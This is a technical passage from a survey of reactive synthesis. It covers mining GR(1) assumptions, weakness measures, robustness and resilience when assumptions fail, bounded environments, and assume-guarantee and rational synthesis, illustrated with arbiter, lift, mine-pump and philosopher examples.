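In *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011), Li, Dworkin and Seshia have the engineer write templates, or formulas with blanks. Their method fills each blank with a variable or its negation, looks for a resulting formula that the counterstrategy satisfies, and adds the negation of that formula as an assumption. A template with blanks for all three lift buttons has $2^3 = 8$ versions, only one of which holds on the counterstrategy, and the number doubles with each further variable. The engineer can also supply scenarios, which are examples of environment behaviour that the assumptions must allow. The search always ends because the set of versions is finite, but it fails if the right assumption fits no template, and the assumptions it finds may not be as weak as possible. Li and colleagues tested the method on the AMBA bus arbiter after deleting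 the assumption that the slaves are ready infinitely often, and later studies reused this benchmark.

Alur and colleagues instead read the structure of the formula off the counterstrategy's graph, ignoring the signals at first. They look for three kinds of fact that hold on every path:

- From some point on, the path stays among states that lie on cycles. The negation becomes a recurring condition.
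- The path visits at least one state in a given set. To test a set, the algorithm deletes it and checks whether the start can still reach a cycle. The negation becomes an invariant.
- The path visits such a set and then moves to one of its successors. The negation becomes a rule about consecutive steps.

The algorithm then replaces each state with the inputs the environment plays there, using only the variables the engineer has selected. Fewer variables give a shorter but stronger assumption. For example, if every path visits a state where $c$ is high and $r$ is low, selecting both variables gives $G\neg(c \wedge \neg r)$, while selecting only $c$ gives $G\neg c$.

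Each candidate is the weakest of its form for the selected variables, and selecting more variables does not increase the number of candidates. The engineer limits the depth of the search, so it always ends but may miss a deeper solution. On the AMBA benchmark, the first counterstrategy had five states and produced five candidates, including the deleted assumption. However, the team had restricted the algorithm to building recurring conditions from the slaves' ready signal alone, which provided much of the answer in advance.

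*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) avoids this choice of variables. The method picks one play of the counterstrategy at random and builds two Boolean formulas about it, with a separate copy of each variable for each state. One formula describes the environment's moves, and the other describes the guarantees in an unrealizable core. The formulas contradict each other because the play violates the guarantees. A solver then computes a Craig interpolant, a formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only variables that occur in both.

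Their example simplifies the arbiter to the assumption $GF\neg r$ and the guarantees $G(c \to \neg v)$ and $GF(g \wedge v)$. The counterstrategy alternates between state 1, where $r$ and $c$ are high, and state 2, where only $c$ is high. Leaving out the starting state, which plays no part here, the formulas are:

- **Environment:** $r_1 \wedge c_1 \wedge \neg r_2 \wedge c_2$
- **Guarantees:** $(c_1 \to \neg v_1) \wedge (c_2 \to \neg v_2) \wedge ((g_1 \wedge v_1) \vee (g_2 \wedge v_2))$
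- **Interpolant:** $c_1 \wedge c_2$

The interpolant does not contain the request signal because the guarantees do not mention it. The interpolant implies $FG c$, meaning that $c$ eventually stays high forever. Adding the negation, $GF \neg c$, as an assumption makes the specification realizable. If an engineer using the pattern method had selected only $r$, the recurring candidate would have been the useless $GF\,\text{false}$.

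The algorithm can translate an interpolant back to temporal logic only if the interpolant is a conjunction of separate conditions on individual states. Otherwise it returns "false" and abandons that branch. Short plays can also yield too few candidate assumptions. For the lift, the first interpolant gives only the assumption that there is a request at the start, which contradicts the specification. After the algorithm unrolls the play's loop once into extra states, it also finds $GF p$ and $G(\neg p \to X p)$.

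Cavezza and Alrajeh prove that their procedure terminates, with a bound doubly exponential in the number of variables. But they count "false" as a successful refinement, so the proof does not guarantee a usable assumption. They also do not prove that their assumptions are the weakest of their form.

They compared interpolation with the pattern method on six specifications, allowing each up to 24 hours. For the pattern method, they selected five random sets of variables at each step. The table shows how often a candidate resolved the unrealizable core behind the counterstrategy it came from.

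| Specification | Interpolation | Patterns, random variables |
|---|---|---|
| AMBA, 2 masters | 88% | 5% |
| AMBA, 4 masters | 100% | 1% |
| AMBA, 8 masters | 100% | 0.4% |
| Lego colour sorter | 45% | 2% |
| Self-balancing robot | 100% | 81% |
| Humanoid robot | 100% | 100% |

The pattern method found no solution for the colour sorter or the arbiter with eight masters, while interpolation solved both. For the last two robots, interpolation finished within ten seconds with two and three solutions, while the pattern method found 873 and 43 over the full day. Random selection reasonably approximates an engineer who has no idea what is wrong, but it understates how well the pattern method can work for an engineer who has some idea.

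### Ranking the candidates

Engineers generally want the weakest assumption that works, but the usual test, whether one formula implies the other, cannot rank assumptions about different signals. Suppose three devices can request a bus. Assuming that device 1 requests it infinitely often, $GF r_1$, seems less demanding than assuming that devices 2 and 3 request it together infinitely often, $GF(r_2 \wedge r_3)$, but neither formula implies the other.

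*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) compares assumptions by how much behaviour they allow, using the Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size from fractal geometry. For an invariant, it measures how fast the number of allowed finite prefixes grows with their length, on a scale where 1 means no restriction. Three signals have 8 combinations at each step. $G r_1$ allows 4 of them, so its dimension is $\log_8 4 \approx 0.67$, while $G(r_2 \wedge r_3)$ allows 2 and has dimension $\log_8 2 \approx 0.33$.

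Every satisfiable recurring condition has dimension 1 by itself, however strong it is. The measure therefore has a second number, the dimension of the set of plays that the recurring conditions exclude. $GF r_1$ excludes the plays on which $r_1$ is eventually low forever, which leaves 4 of the 8 combinations per step and gives $\log_8 4 \approx 0.67$. $GF(r_2 \wedge r_3)$ excludes the plays that eventually use only the 6 combinations where $r_2$ and $r_3$ are not both high, which gives $\log_8 6 \approx 0.86$. The second condition therefore counts as stronger. In general, an assumption with a higher first number is weaker, and if the first numbers are equal, the one with the lower second number is weaker.

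In the lift example, all the recurring candidates have the same first number. The second number is 0.5 for $GF p$, 0.60 for $GF(b_2 \vee b_3)$ and 0.70 for $GF b_1$, so $GF p$ is the weakest. The other two cannot be ranked by implication, because neither implies the other.

Among 36 pairs of refinements for the two-master arbiter, the measure distinguished 89% and implication 64%. Among 136 pairs for the four-master arbiter, the measure distinguished 79% and implication 69%. The measure can miss differences that implication detects. For example, "the stop signal is always on" and "once on, the stop signal stays on" both have dimension 0, although the first is stronger. Computing the measure also requires deterministic automata, and building them took 15 hours for the 158 refinements of the eight-master arbiter.

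An assumption that is weak by this measure can still be unsafe. In a version of the lift example with an alarm that stops the lift, "the alarm never sounds" ranks as slightly weaker than "nobody ever requests floor 1". Cavezza and colleagues find this intuitive, because the alarm assumption excludes only plays that end with the lift stopped. But a safety engineer would want the controller to handle those plays most of all.

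### Unnecessary assumptions

The loop never removes assumptions, so an early one may become unnecessary once a later one excludes the same counterstrategies. One AMBA refinement in the study by Alur and colleagues combined the deleted assumption, which was sufficient alone, with an extra invariant. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) addresses this by looking for minimal refinements during the search.

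Handwritten assumptions can also be unnecessary. According to *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* (2023), controllers synthesized from such specifications are correct but fragile, because they meet their guarantees only in very specific environments. The paper proposes keeping all the guarantees and reducing the assumptions to a locally minimal set, where removing any remaining assumption would make the specification unrealizable.

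A minimal set of assumptions is not always a weak one. If the lift's specification contained both $GF p$ and $G(\neg p \to X p)$, either alone would suffice, so an algorithm could keep the second, which is stronger, and drop the first.

### Whether a mined assumption is true

The main objection to mining is that it chooses assumptions because they would make the specification realizable, without evidence that they are true of the environment. The algorithm finds an environment behaviour that defeats the controller and adds an assumption that rules it out.

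A standard example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The environment wins by producing both at once, so the obvious repair is to assume that this never happens. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this assumption "for simplicity" in a hand-written specification, although high water and methane could well occur together in a real mine.

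Realizability is also a weak test of a repaired specification's quality. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, one hand-written assumption made robot specifications realizable but let the controllers abandon their tasks. The mining loop would have accepted this assumption because the loop checks only that the assumptions are consistent, not that the environment can satisfy them no matter what the system does.

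One reply is that mining only produces candidate assumptions, and engineers decide which to accept. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter that may grant access to a resource only when an external signal allows it. The environment wins by withholding the signal forever. They consider this behaviour not necessarily realistic, so they add the assumption that the signal comes infinitely often. They justify the assumption by what they know about the resource, and the counterstrategy only shows where to apply that knowledge.

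Review works best when there are few candidates and the errors are obvious. An engineer would quickly reject the AMBA refinement that implies master 0 never requests the bus after the first step. Nobody is likely to review 873 solutions for a self-balancing robot with the same care. The published case studies are also weak evidence that review works, because Alur and colleagues knew which assumption they had deleted when they judged the AMBA candidates.

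Language models could supply some of the missing background knowledge, but in 2025 and 2026 they have mostly been used for related tasks. *INPROVF* (2025) uses them to repair robot controllers after an assumption has failed. *Natural Synthesis* uses them to write controllers from specifications, after removing comments, descriptions and titles to avoid giving hints. A model that proposed assumptions would need this kind of information, because the formula alone does not show whether $b_1$ is a lift button or a methane sensor. A synthesis tool could then check whether the proposed assumption is sufficient, but not whether it is true.

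Another reply is to check candidates against recorded behaviour. This works for safety assumptions, since a log with two idle steps in a row, for example, refutes $G(\neg p \to X p)$. But no finite log can refute a liveness assumption such as $GF p$, so preferring weak assumptions favours ones that are hard to test. An engineer can replace $GF p$ with a deadline, such as a request at least once an hour, which is stronger but testable.

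Even a log without violations covers only the conditions under which it was recorded, and people may behave differently once a new controller is running. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* starts from recorded behaviour instead of a failed synthesis. Assumptions learned this way have some evidence behind them but may not be sufficient for the task.

The objection is weakest when the assumption serves as a requirement on a component that engineers have yet to build, a use that Alur and colleagues also suggest for mined assumptions. For example, designers of bus slaves can verify, before connecting them, that the slaves are ready infinitely often, whereas no one can check assumptions about lift passengers or methane this way.

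## What a controller does when its assumptions fail

Once the environment has broken a safety assumption, the implication $A \to G$ allows the controller to do anything. Even the strict implication used in GR(1) constrains the controller only until the violation.

Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If too many arrive, the controller may serve none of them and still be correct. It would be better to ignore the extra planes or respond a little more slowly. If the controller has the resources to handle this particular group of planes, it has no reason to reduce service.

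Synthesis tools can produce controllers that stop pursuing their guarantees once an assumption fails. In *Specification-Centered Robustness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues report several with a "sulk state", which the controller enters the first time the environment violates an assumption and never leaves. They point out that a synthesis tool lacks a human designer's sense of what behaviour would be natural.

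### Tolerating more violations

A controller may be able to tolerate some violations of an assumption even if the specification is unrealizable without that assumption. Suppose a corridor has cells 1 to 4 from left to right, with a stairwell in cell 4. At each step a robot can stay or move one cell left or right. It must never enter cell 4, and it must visit cell 1 infinitely often. The safety assumption is that the robot moves as commanded. A violation is a slip, which takes the robot one cell to the right instead.

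One method, by Topcu and colleagues, weakens the safety assumptions before synthesis, as finely as GR(1) allows without extra output signals. For the robot, the weaker assumption that it never slips in cell 3 is enough to keep it out of the stairwell, however often it slips elsewhere. But it could still slip every time it reaches cell 2 and never get to cell 1.

Another method assumes a limit on how often violations occur. Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, call a system $k$-resilient if it can recover from groups of up to $k$ violations infinitely many times, as long as it has time to recover after each group. *DCSYNTH* (2017) specifies this recovery time as at least $b$ consecutive steps without a violation. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu adapted $k$-resilience to GR(1) in 2014.

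To find the $k$-resilient states, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues starts with all the safe states. It then repeatedly removes those from which up to $k$ violations could stop the system from returning to the remaining set. For the robot and $k = 1$, this takes two rounds:

1. The set is {1, 2, 3}. A slip in cell 3 leads to the stairwell, so the algorithm removes cell 3. A slip in cell 1 or 2 leads to another cell in the set, so both stay.
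2. The set is {1, 2}. A slip in cell 2 now leads out of the set, but the environment has used its one violation, so the robot can go straight back. Nothing changes, and the algorithm stops.

For $k = 2$, cell 2 is also excluded because the robot could slip again in cell 3 before it returned, which leaves only cell 1.

The robot must also keep visiting cell 1. A slip in cell 2 leaves it two moves from cell 1, so it needs two steps without a slip after each one. Under this condition, a robot that starts in cell 1 or 2 and always heads left meets both guarantees. The original specification would also let it wait in cell 3 between visits, but a resilient controller has to avoid this even while the assumption holds.

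If violations are rare, they are much less likely to exceed a limit on the number in close succession than the same limit on the total. Huang and colleagues consider an aircraft that operates for 20 hours, with a component failure every 10 hours on average and a repair time of 36 seconds. If the system tolerates three failures in total, the chance of exceeding that limit is 14.3%. If it tolerates three in close succession, the chance is about one in 500 million. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a common cause, such as a lightning strike, could produce several at once.

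*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) shows that resilience analysis can also reveal mistakes in a specification. In one example, a delivery robot must visit a goal region, one cell away from an obstacle, whenever it receives a signal. Ehlers and Raman expected the robot to tolerate one movement error, but according to the analysis it could tolerate five. The specification allowed the environment to send the signal only after the robot had reported that it was ready, and no guarantee required the robot ever to do so. The robot could therefore stay away from the obstacle by never reporting that it was ready. Adding the missing guarantee reduced the tolerance to one error.

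A designer may have to choose which assumptions to protect, because tolerating more violations of one can mean tolerating fewer of another. The method of Ehlers and Topcu lists all the choices in which no assumption can be allowed more violations without allowing another fewer. A related approach maximizes the number of disturbances a controller can withstand. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* extends this approach from safety to a much wider range of objectives. The resulting controllers need no more memory than ordinary winning strategies, and computing them adds only polynomial overhead.

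Engineers can also add recovery transitions to a finished controller. These specify how it responds to a violated assumption wherever it could still meet all its guarantees if the assumptions held from then on. For example, a recovery transition could send the robot back from cell 3 after a slip. But it would not change the controller's normal behaviour, so if the robot usually waits in cell 3, a single slip could still put it in the stairwell.

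### Limiting the damage

When the environment violates an assumption, the controller sometimes cannot meet every guarantee. Robust synthesis allows the controller to make errors in this case but limits them according to how badly the environment has violated the assumptions.

For safety properties, *Specification-Centered Robustness* assigns a cost to each violation. Let $d_e(w)$ be the total cost of the environment's violations on a finite play $w$, and $d_s(w)$ the total cost of the system's. A controller is $k$-robust if there is a constant $d$ such that every finite play $w$ of the controller satisfies

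$$d_s(w) \leq k \cdot d_e(w) + d$$

Here $k$ is the number of system errors allowed per environment error, not the number of violations in a group. The constant $d$ is the fixed number of additional errors allowed.

The paper's example is an arbiter that must answer each request at the next step and never grant both clients at once. The assumption is that the clients never make requests at the same time. The team compared three controllers that are all correct under this assumption:

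- The first, which the tool Lily synthesized, can make infinitely many errors after a single double request, so it is not robust for any $k$.
- The second can respond to a double request by granting neither client. This is two errors for one violation, and the controller is 2-robust.
- The third grants one of the two clients and is 1-robust. No controller can do better, because the guarantees conflict after every double request.

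The designer has to set the costs and decide how to count errors after the first. For example, if a client makes two requests in a row and gets no grant, this could count as one error or two. For safety specifications, an algorithm can decide in time quadratic in the number of states whether a robust controller exists. Finding one with the smallest $k$ takes longer, and the bound on the running time grows at least with the fifth power of the number of states.

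*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) applies a simpler requirement to GR(1): finitely many violations of the safety assumptions may cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. The winning condition of the resulting game is a conjunction of two implications of the form $GF p \to GF q$. Any violation could be the last, so the controller has to try to recover after each one.

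### Broken liveness assumptions

These methods depend on detecting a violation when it happens, which is impossible for liveness assumptions because no finite run violates them. The controller therefore cannot wait for such an assumption to fail and then switch to an emergency mode. It also cannot respond by breaking a safety guarantee, because it would have to do so at a particular step, and if the environment still met all its assumptions afterwards, the controller would have violated the specification.

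Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, therefore count how many properties fail instead of how often they fail. In their example, five philosophers sit around a table and share a chopstick with each neighbour. Neighbours cannot eat at the same time, and nobody who is eating has to stop while still hungry. The assumption is that everyone who eats eventually stops being hungry, and the liveness guarantee is that every hungry philosopher eventually eats. The number who starve if philosopher 1 never stops eating depends on the scheduler:

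| Scheduler | Who starves |
|---|---|
| Lets one philosopher eat at a time | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Lets a pair eat and waits for both to finish | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Lets two eat and replaces each one separately | 2 and 5 |

All three schedulers satisfy the original specification. A designer can exclude the first two by requiring that at most two liveness guarantees fail if one assumption fails. The safety guarantees must hold in any case.

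One such requirement may not be enough. Suppose there are seven philosophers, and one scheduler lets two eat at once while another lets three. If one philosopher never stops eating, both schedulers can ensure that only that philosopher's two neighbours starve. But if two never stop, all five others starve under the first scheduler and only four starve under the second. The designer can therefore set a separate limit on the damage for each number of broken assumptions.

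The combined requirements become a conjunction of $r$ implications, each in the form of a GR(1) winning condition. For a game with $N$ states, $T$ transitions, $m$ assumptions and $n$ guarantees, the algorithm takes $O(N^r T (mn)^{r(r+1)} r!)$ time, which rises steeply with $r$. Rewriting the requirements in this form can also make them exponentially longer. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) combines this approach with recovery from temporary safety violations.

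### Changing the specification after a violation

Engineers can also treat a violation as evidence that the specification was wrong. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) present a method that lets a robot detect broken safety assumptions while it works and relax them. The method then suggests new skills that would make the task possible again.

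Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, weaken the specification itself. They start from a recorded trace that violates an assumption and look for a realizable specification that allows the trace. The new assumptions must be weaker than the old ones, and the guarantees must be the same or weaker. The method can add a condition to a rule so that the rule applies less often, add another way to satisfy it, or replace an immediate obligation with an eventual one. It first weakens only the assumptions. If none of the resulting specifications is realizable, it takes plays from a counterstrategy, weakens the guarantees to allow them, and repeats this until it finds realizable specifications.

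In one example, a bus arbiter must not grant access while the bus is locked. The original assumption is that the bus is never locked, but in the recorded trace it is locked at the first step. A simpler baseline method deletes the violated assumption and then as few guarantees as possible, in this case the rule against granting access to a locked bus. The learning method keeps all four guarantees by assuming instead that the bus is unlocked infinitely often and that there are no requests or grants while it is locked.

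The team tested both methods on five small specifications, with one violation trace each:

| Specification | Signals | Candidates explored | Guarantees after deletion | Guarantees after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | 5 | 831 | one lost | all kept |
| Lift | 7 | 21 | all kept | all kept |
| Mine pump | 3 | 4,571 | one lost | one weakened |
| Traffic light | 4 | 12 | one lost | all kept |
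| Two traffic lights | 5 | 21 | all kept | all kept |

Georgescu and colleagues rank the learned specification above the baseline in all five cases, but that ranking partly reflects their preference for strong assumptions. For the lift and the two traffic lights, deletion kept every guarantee under weaker assumptions, so the resulting controllers are guaranteed to work in more environments. The arbiter needs only the assumption that the bus is unlocked infinitely often. The learned specification also assumes that no requests arrive while the bus is locked, so after a single such request the controller would no longer have to meet its guarantees.

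The team prefers strong assumptions because one violation is little evidence of what the environment will do next. If the method weakens an assumption in the wrong way, a second violation may force it to weaken the assumption further, until it can no longer keep all the guarantees. This justifies caution if engineers can replace the controller after each violation. But the search is too slow to run during operation, so the team suggests preparing specifications in advance for failures engineers expect. An unexpected violation would still leave the controller without guarantees until a replacement was ready.

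The mine pump result has a more serious problem. Georgescu and colleagues report that all five solutions keep the original guarantees, but the specification they list for the pump weakens one of them, the rule that the pump must be off one step after a methane reading. The rule no longer applies if methane and high water are both present at that next step. The learned assumption is that the two never occur together while the pump is on.

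Suppose high water and methane both appear while the pump is off. If the controller leaves it off and both then disappear, the water rule requires the pump to be on at the next step, while the methane rule requires it to be off. The controller can avoid this conflict only by switching the pump on as soon as both appear, which breaks the assumption and frees the controller from its guarantees. The specification is therefore realizable only because the controller can run the pump in methane, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

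### Violations beyond the limit

Weakened assumptions, $k$-resilience and recovery transitions all enlarge the set of environments in which the controller meets its guarantees, but they require nothing of it outside that set. Suppose the robot slips from cell 2 to cell 3, returns to cell 2 and immediately slips again. A controller synthesized on the assumption of two clear steps after a slip may now do anything, even though the robot could still turn back from cell 3.

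Robust synthesis does not have the same cut-off, but Bloem and colleagues object that it considers only the worst case. Suppose a delay is unavoidable in some arrangements of 101 planes but not in others. A controller that causes the same delay in every arrangement has the same worst case as one that causes it only when necessary, so robust synthesis ranks them equally. Best-effort synthesis would rule out the first controller, because the second does at least as well in every arrangement and better in some.

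## Environments with limited memory or goals of their own

To write an assumption, a designer has to know which inputs the environment will send. Sometimes the designer knows instead that the environment is a simple device with little memory, or that it is another program with its own task. Either fact rules out some of the environment's strategies, even without a formula describing its inputs.

### A bounded number of states

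*Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments* (Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues, 2011) requires the system to win only against environments that are finite-state machines with at most $k$ states. A one-state environment sends the same input at every step, so the specification "if the input $r$ is true now, it is true forever" holds whatever the system does and is therefore realizable for $k = 1$. An unrestricted environment can violate this specification by making $r$ true and then false.

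A bound can also let the controller learn which environment it faces. Suppose we weaken the foresight example $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$ to $FG(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, so that the outputs must predict the inputs only from some step on. Against a one-state environment, the controller can read the first input and repeat it forever. The original formula remains unrealizable if the controller moves first, because it has to guess its first output.

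Yet no one-state environment defeats every controller for the original formula, because for either constant input some controller guesses correctly. Kupferman and colleagues prove that determinacy can fail this way for every $k$, so a specification that is unrealizable against small environments may have no counterstrategy.

The bound also makes synthesis slower. For a specification given as a deterministic Büchi automaton, ordinary synthesis takes quadratic time. The algorithm for bounded environments adds a monitor, which declares the system the winner as soon as no $k$-state machine could have produced the inputs so far. The monitor's number of states can be doubly exponential in $k$. Suppose the environment might be a lock that opens on a secret binary word of length $k$. Such a lock needs about $k$ states. The monitor must keep track of which words the system has already tried, because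 a lock that stayed shut on a word cannot open on it later. There are $2^k$ words, and so $2^{2^k}$ possible sets of tried words. The 2011 paper leaves open whether a different algorithm could avoid this doubly exponential growth.

Limiting the environment's memory makes even checking a finished controller harder. Checking takes polynomial time against all environments but is coNP-complete against environments with at most $k$ states, because a violating input sequence counts only if an environment that small can produce it.

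The complexity drops to a single exponential in $k$ for absolute liveness properties, which remain true when any finite prefix is added to a play. The controller first plays a test sequence, whose length is exponential in $k$, to identify the environment's machine, and then uses a strategy designed for that machine. This approach cannot enforce safety properties, because a violation during the tests would be permanent.

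An environment with limited memory can still defeat the controller. For example, a client with only one state beats the arbiter with cancellations by requesting and cancelling at every step. A small bound on memory is more useful when the environment is fixed but unknown. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) models this case with memoryless environments, which always make the same choice in the same state of the game. Each memoryless strategy represents one environment the controller might meet, and the controller can learn what that environment does in a state by visiting it once.

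### Inputs that repeat

Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications*, limit the input sequence instead of the machine that produces it. They consider lassos, which consist of a finite beginning $u$ followed by a loop $v$ that repeats forever. A $k$-lasso-precise controller must satisfy the specification on every input lasso in which $u$ and $v$ together have length $k$.

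Their example is an arbiter whose clients keep their requests up until they have finished with the resource. The arbiter must eventually answer every request and never serve two clients at once. It also may not take the resource from a client that will later lower its request:

$$G(g_i \wedge r_i \wedge F\neg r_i \to X g_i)$$

This specification is unrealizable because the arbiter cannot tell a slow client, which must keep its grant, from a stuck one, which must give way to the other client. With lassos of length $k$, any $k$ consecutive steps include the whole loop. A client that has kept its request up for $k$ steps will therefore never lower it, so the arbiter can withdraw the grant, in effect using a timeout. If a client takes more than $k$ steps and then finishes, the arbiter may already have broken the rule that a slow client keeps its grant.

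A controller that is correct against all $k$-state environments is also correct on lassos of length $k$. The converse requires longer lassos, because a $k$-state environment and an $n$-state controller can together produce input patterns of length up to $kn$. The required lasso length therefore depends on the size of the controller as well as the size of the environment.

The synthesis time is polynomial in the size of the specification's deterministic automaton and exponential in $k$. Dimitrova and colleagues tested a version of the arbiter by fixing the number of controller states and searching for a controller of that size:

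| Clients | Lasso length | Controller states | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | found | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | none exists | 17 s |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | found | 3 min 7 s |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | no answer | timed out |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | found | 1 min 24 s |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | none exists | 27 min |

These lassos are far shorter than the input patterns of most real clients. Dimitrova and colleagues suggest that designers may find it easier to estimate the size of an environment than to write an assumption in temporal logic, but the method can use only very small estimates.

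Some specifications remain unrealizable for every bound. If an arbiter may grant only after a signal $w$, an environment that never sends $w$ defeats it with a lasso of length 1. For such specifications, the team looks for a controller that is correct on as many lassos as possible. For one client and lassos of length 3, the best three-state controller they found was correct on 88% of them. This percentage weights all input sequences equally, so it is not the probability of success with an actual client, which may keep producing one of the sequences on which the controller fails.

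### Assume-guarantee synthesis

An environment with its own goal is not usually trying to make the system fail. Brenguier and colleagues call the fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction", though a sound one. The simplest way to use the environment's goal is to make it an assumption, but the system could then win by preventing the environment from achieving it.

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, avoid this for a pair of processes that they design together. They start from two unfinished programs, $P_1$ and $P_2$, with specifications $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. The algorithm must complete them as $P_1'$ and $P_2'$ so that three conditions hold whenever both processes get infinitely many turns:

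- $P_1'$ satisfies $\varphi_2 \to \varphi_1$ with every possible completion of $P_2$.
- $P_2'$ satisfies $\varphi_1 \to \varphi_2$ with every possible completion of $P_1$.
- $P_1'$ and $P_2'$ together satisfy both specifications.

Mutual exclusion serves as a test problem. Each process must eventually enter its critical section after requesting access, but the two must never be in their critical sections at the same time. If the processes only have to succeed together, synthesis may return two processes that each hand over the turn and wait to get it back. One of them then waits forever if the other stops requesting access. If each process has to succeed with an arbitrary partner, there is no solution, since that partner could enter its critical section at any time. Assume-guarantee synthesis produces Peterson's protocol, in which a process waits only while the other is also requesting access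 and has priority.

The method computes a secure equilibrium. In a secure equilibrium, each player aims first to satisfy its own specification and second to make the other player's fail, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

### Rational synthesis

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, consider a system whose environment consists of agents with known objectives. The algorithm returns a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The resulting play must satisfy the system's specification. Once the system's strategy is fixed, the agents' strategies must also form a solution to the game among themselves, in one of three senses:

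- **Dominant strategies:** whatever the others do, an agent that could meet its objective with any strategy meets it with the suggested one.
- **Nash equilibrium:** no agent that fails its objective could meet it by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.
- **Subgame-perfect equilibrium:** the same is true after every finite history, including histories that the suggested strategies would never produce.

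In their example, two peers on a network each want to download infinitely often, but a peer can download only while the other uploads. Neither can guarantee this against a hostile partner. If peer 0 announces that it will upload at the first step and afterwards copy peer 1's previous action, then peer 1 can download infinitely often only if it uploads infinitely often, which lets peer 0 reach its own goal.

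For LTL objectives, all three versions are 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as ordinary LTL synthesis.

### One example under both definitions

Bloem and colleagues compare the two approaches on a pair of processes that can be thought of as a beacon and a repeater. The beacon's output $a$ must be on infinitely often but never twice in a row. The repeater's output $b$ must follow $a$ with a delay of one step:

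$$\varphi_1 = GF a \wedge G(a \to X\neg a) \qquad \varphi_2 = G(a \leftrightarrow X b)$$

Suppose the beacon flashes at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on. One repeater follows a fixed timetable and flashes at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, while another reads $a$ and copies it. Both satisfy $\varphi_2$ with this beacon. A beacon that flashes every second step also satisfies $\varphi_1$, but only the copying repeater satisfies $\varphi_2$ with it.

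A stricter version of $\varphi_2$ adds $G(\neg b \to X b)$, which requires that $b$ is never off twice in a row. The repeater can then succeed only if the beacon flashes at every second step. In the table, the repeater is the system, the beacon is a rational agent, and the solution concept is Nash equilibrium.

| Repeater's specification | Beacon flashes | Repeater | Assume-guarantee solution | Rational solution | Works with every correct beacon |
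|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | every third step | fixed timetable | no | yes | no |
| original | every third step | copies | yes | yes | yes |
| stricter | every second step | copies | no | yes | no |

Rational synthesis accepts the last pair of strategies because the beacon meets its objective and cannot gain by changing. But the beacon could flash at every third step instead, which would still satisfy $\varphi_1$ and would make the repeater fail. Assume-guarantee synthesis finds no solution for the stricter specification.

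If the beacon is the system instead, rational synthesis also accepts a beacon that flashes at every third step, although the stricter repeater then fails. No other repeater strategy would succeed, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. According to Bloem and colleagues, every assume-guarantee solution is also a rational solution under Nash equilibrium, but not the reverse.

An assume-guarantee solution survives replacing one process only if the new process satisfies its own specification alongside the remaining process. The remaining process may prevent this. If $P_1'$ remains, it has to satisfy only $\varphi_2 \to \varphi_1$ with its new partner, and it can do so by making $\varphi_2$ fail. The third condition rules this out only for the original pair.

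### When the environment is not as rational as expected

If the designer is wrong about an agent's objective, the system may lose its guarantee. In the network example, a peer that already has all the files it needs gains nothing by uploading. Peer 0 then downloads nothing, although it has followed its strategy. Assume-guarantee synthesis also depends on the other process's specification, but it doesn't require that process to use a particular strategy to meet it.

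A peer with the right objective may also pursue it badly. A software fault that stops it from uploading affects peer 0 just as hostility would. Limited memory can matter too. Kupferman and colleagues note that bounding the players' memory changes the equilibria of games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even a competent peer may upload only once a year, because "infinitely often" sets no deadline.

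A game can also have several equilibria, which raises the problem of equilibrium selection. If both peers belong to the environment, one Nash equilibrium is that neither ever uploads, since neither can download by changing its own behaviour alone. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) describes the original form of rational synthesis as cooperative, because the designer can tell the agents which equilibrium to play. Fisman and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect agents to follow a suggested strategy when, for example, it is part of a published standard. Programmers who implement such a standard expect to meet other programs that follow it.

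Orna Kupferman and co-workers later proposed a non-cooperative version, in which the system must succeed in every equilibrium that its strategy allows. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) makes the same distinction for objectives that can be partly satisfied. The cooperative version gives the system's value in the best equilibrium, and the non-cooperative version gives its value in the worst.

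The cooperative and non-cooperative versions differ most when an agent doesn't care about the outcome. If the operator of the delivery robot's door has no objective, every operator strategy is an equilibrium. The cooperative version can then be solved by suggesting that the operator open the door, while the non-cooperative version treats the operator as a full adversary. In the beacon example, the non-cooperative version rejects both pairs that fail with some correct beacon.

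Nash equilibria can also depend on threats that an agent has no reason to carry out. Fisman and colleagues illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. It is a Nash equilibrium for the first player to demand everything and the second to reject every proposal. But if the first player offered anything, the second would do better to accept. Subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore excludes the second player's strategy. The problem concerns the agents' threats more than the system's, because the designer can program the system to carry out its threats.

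### From equilibria to contracts

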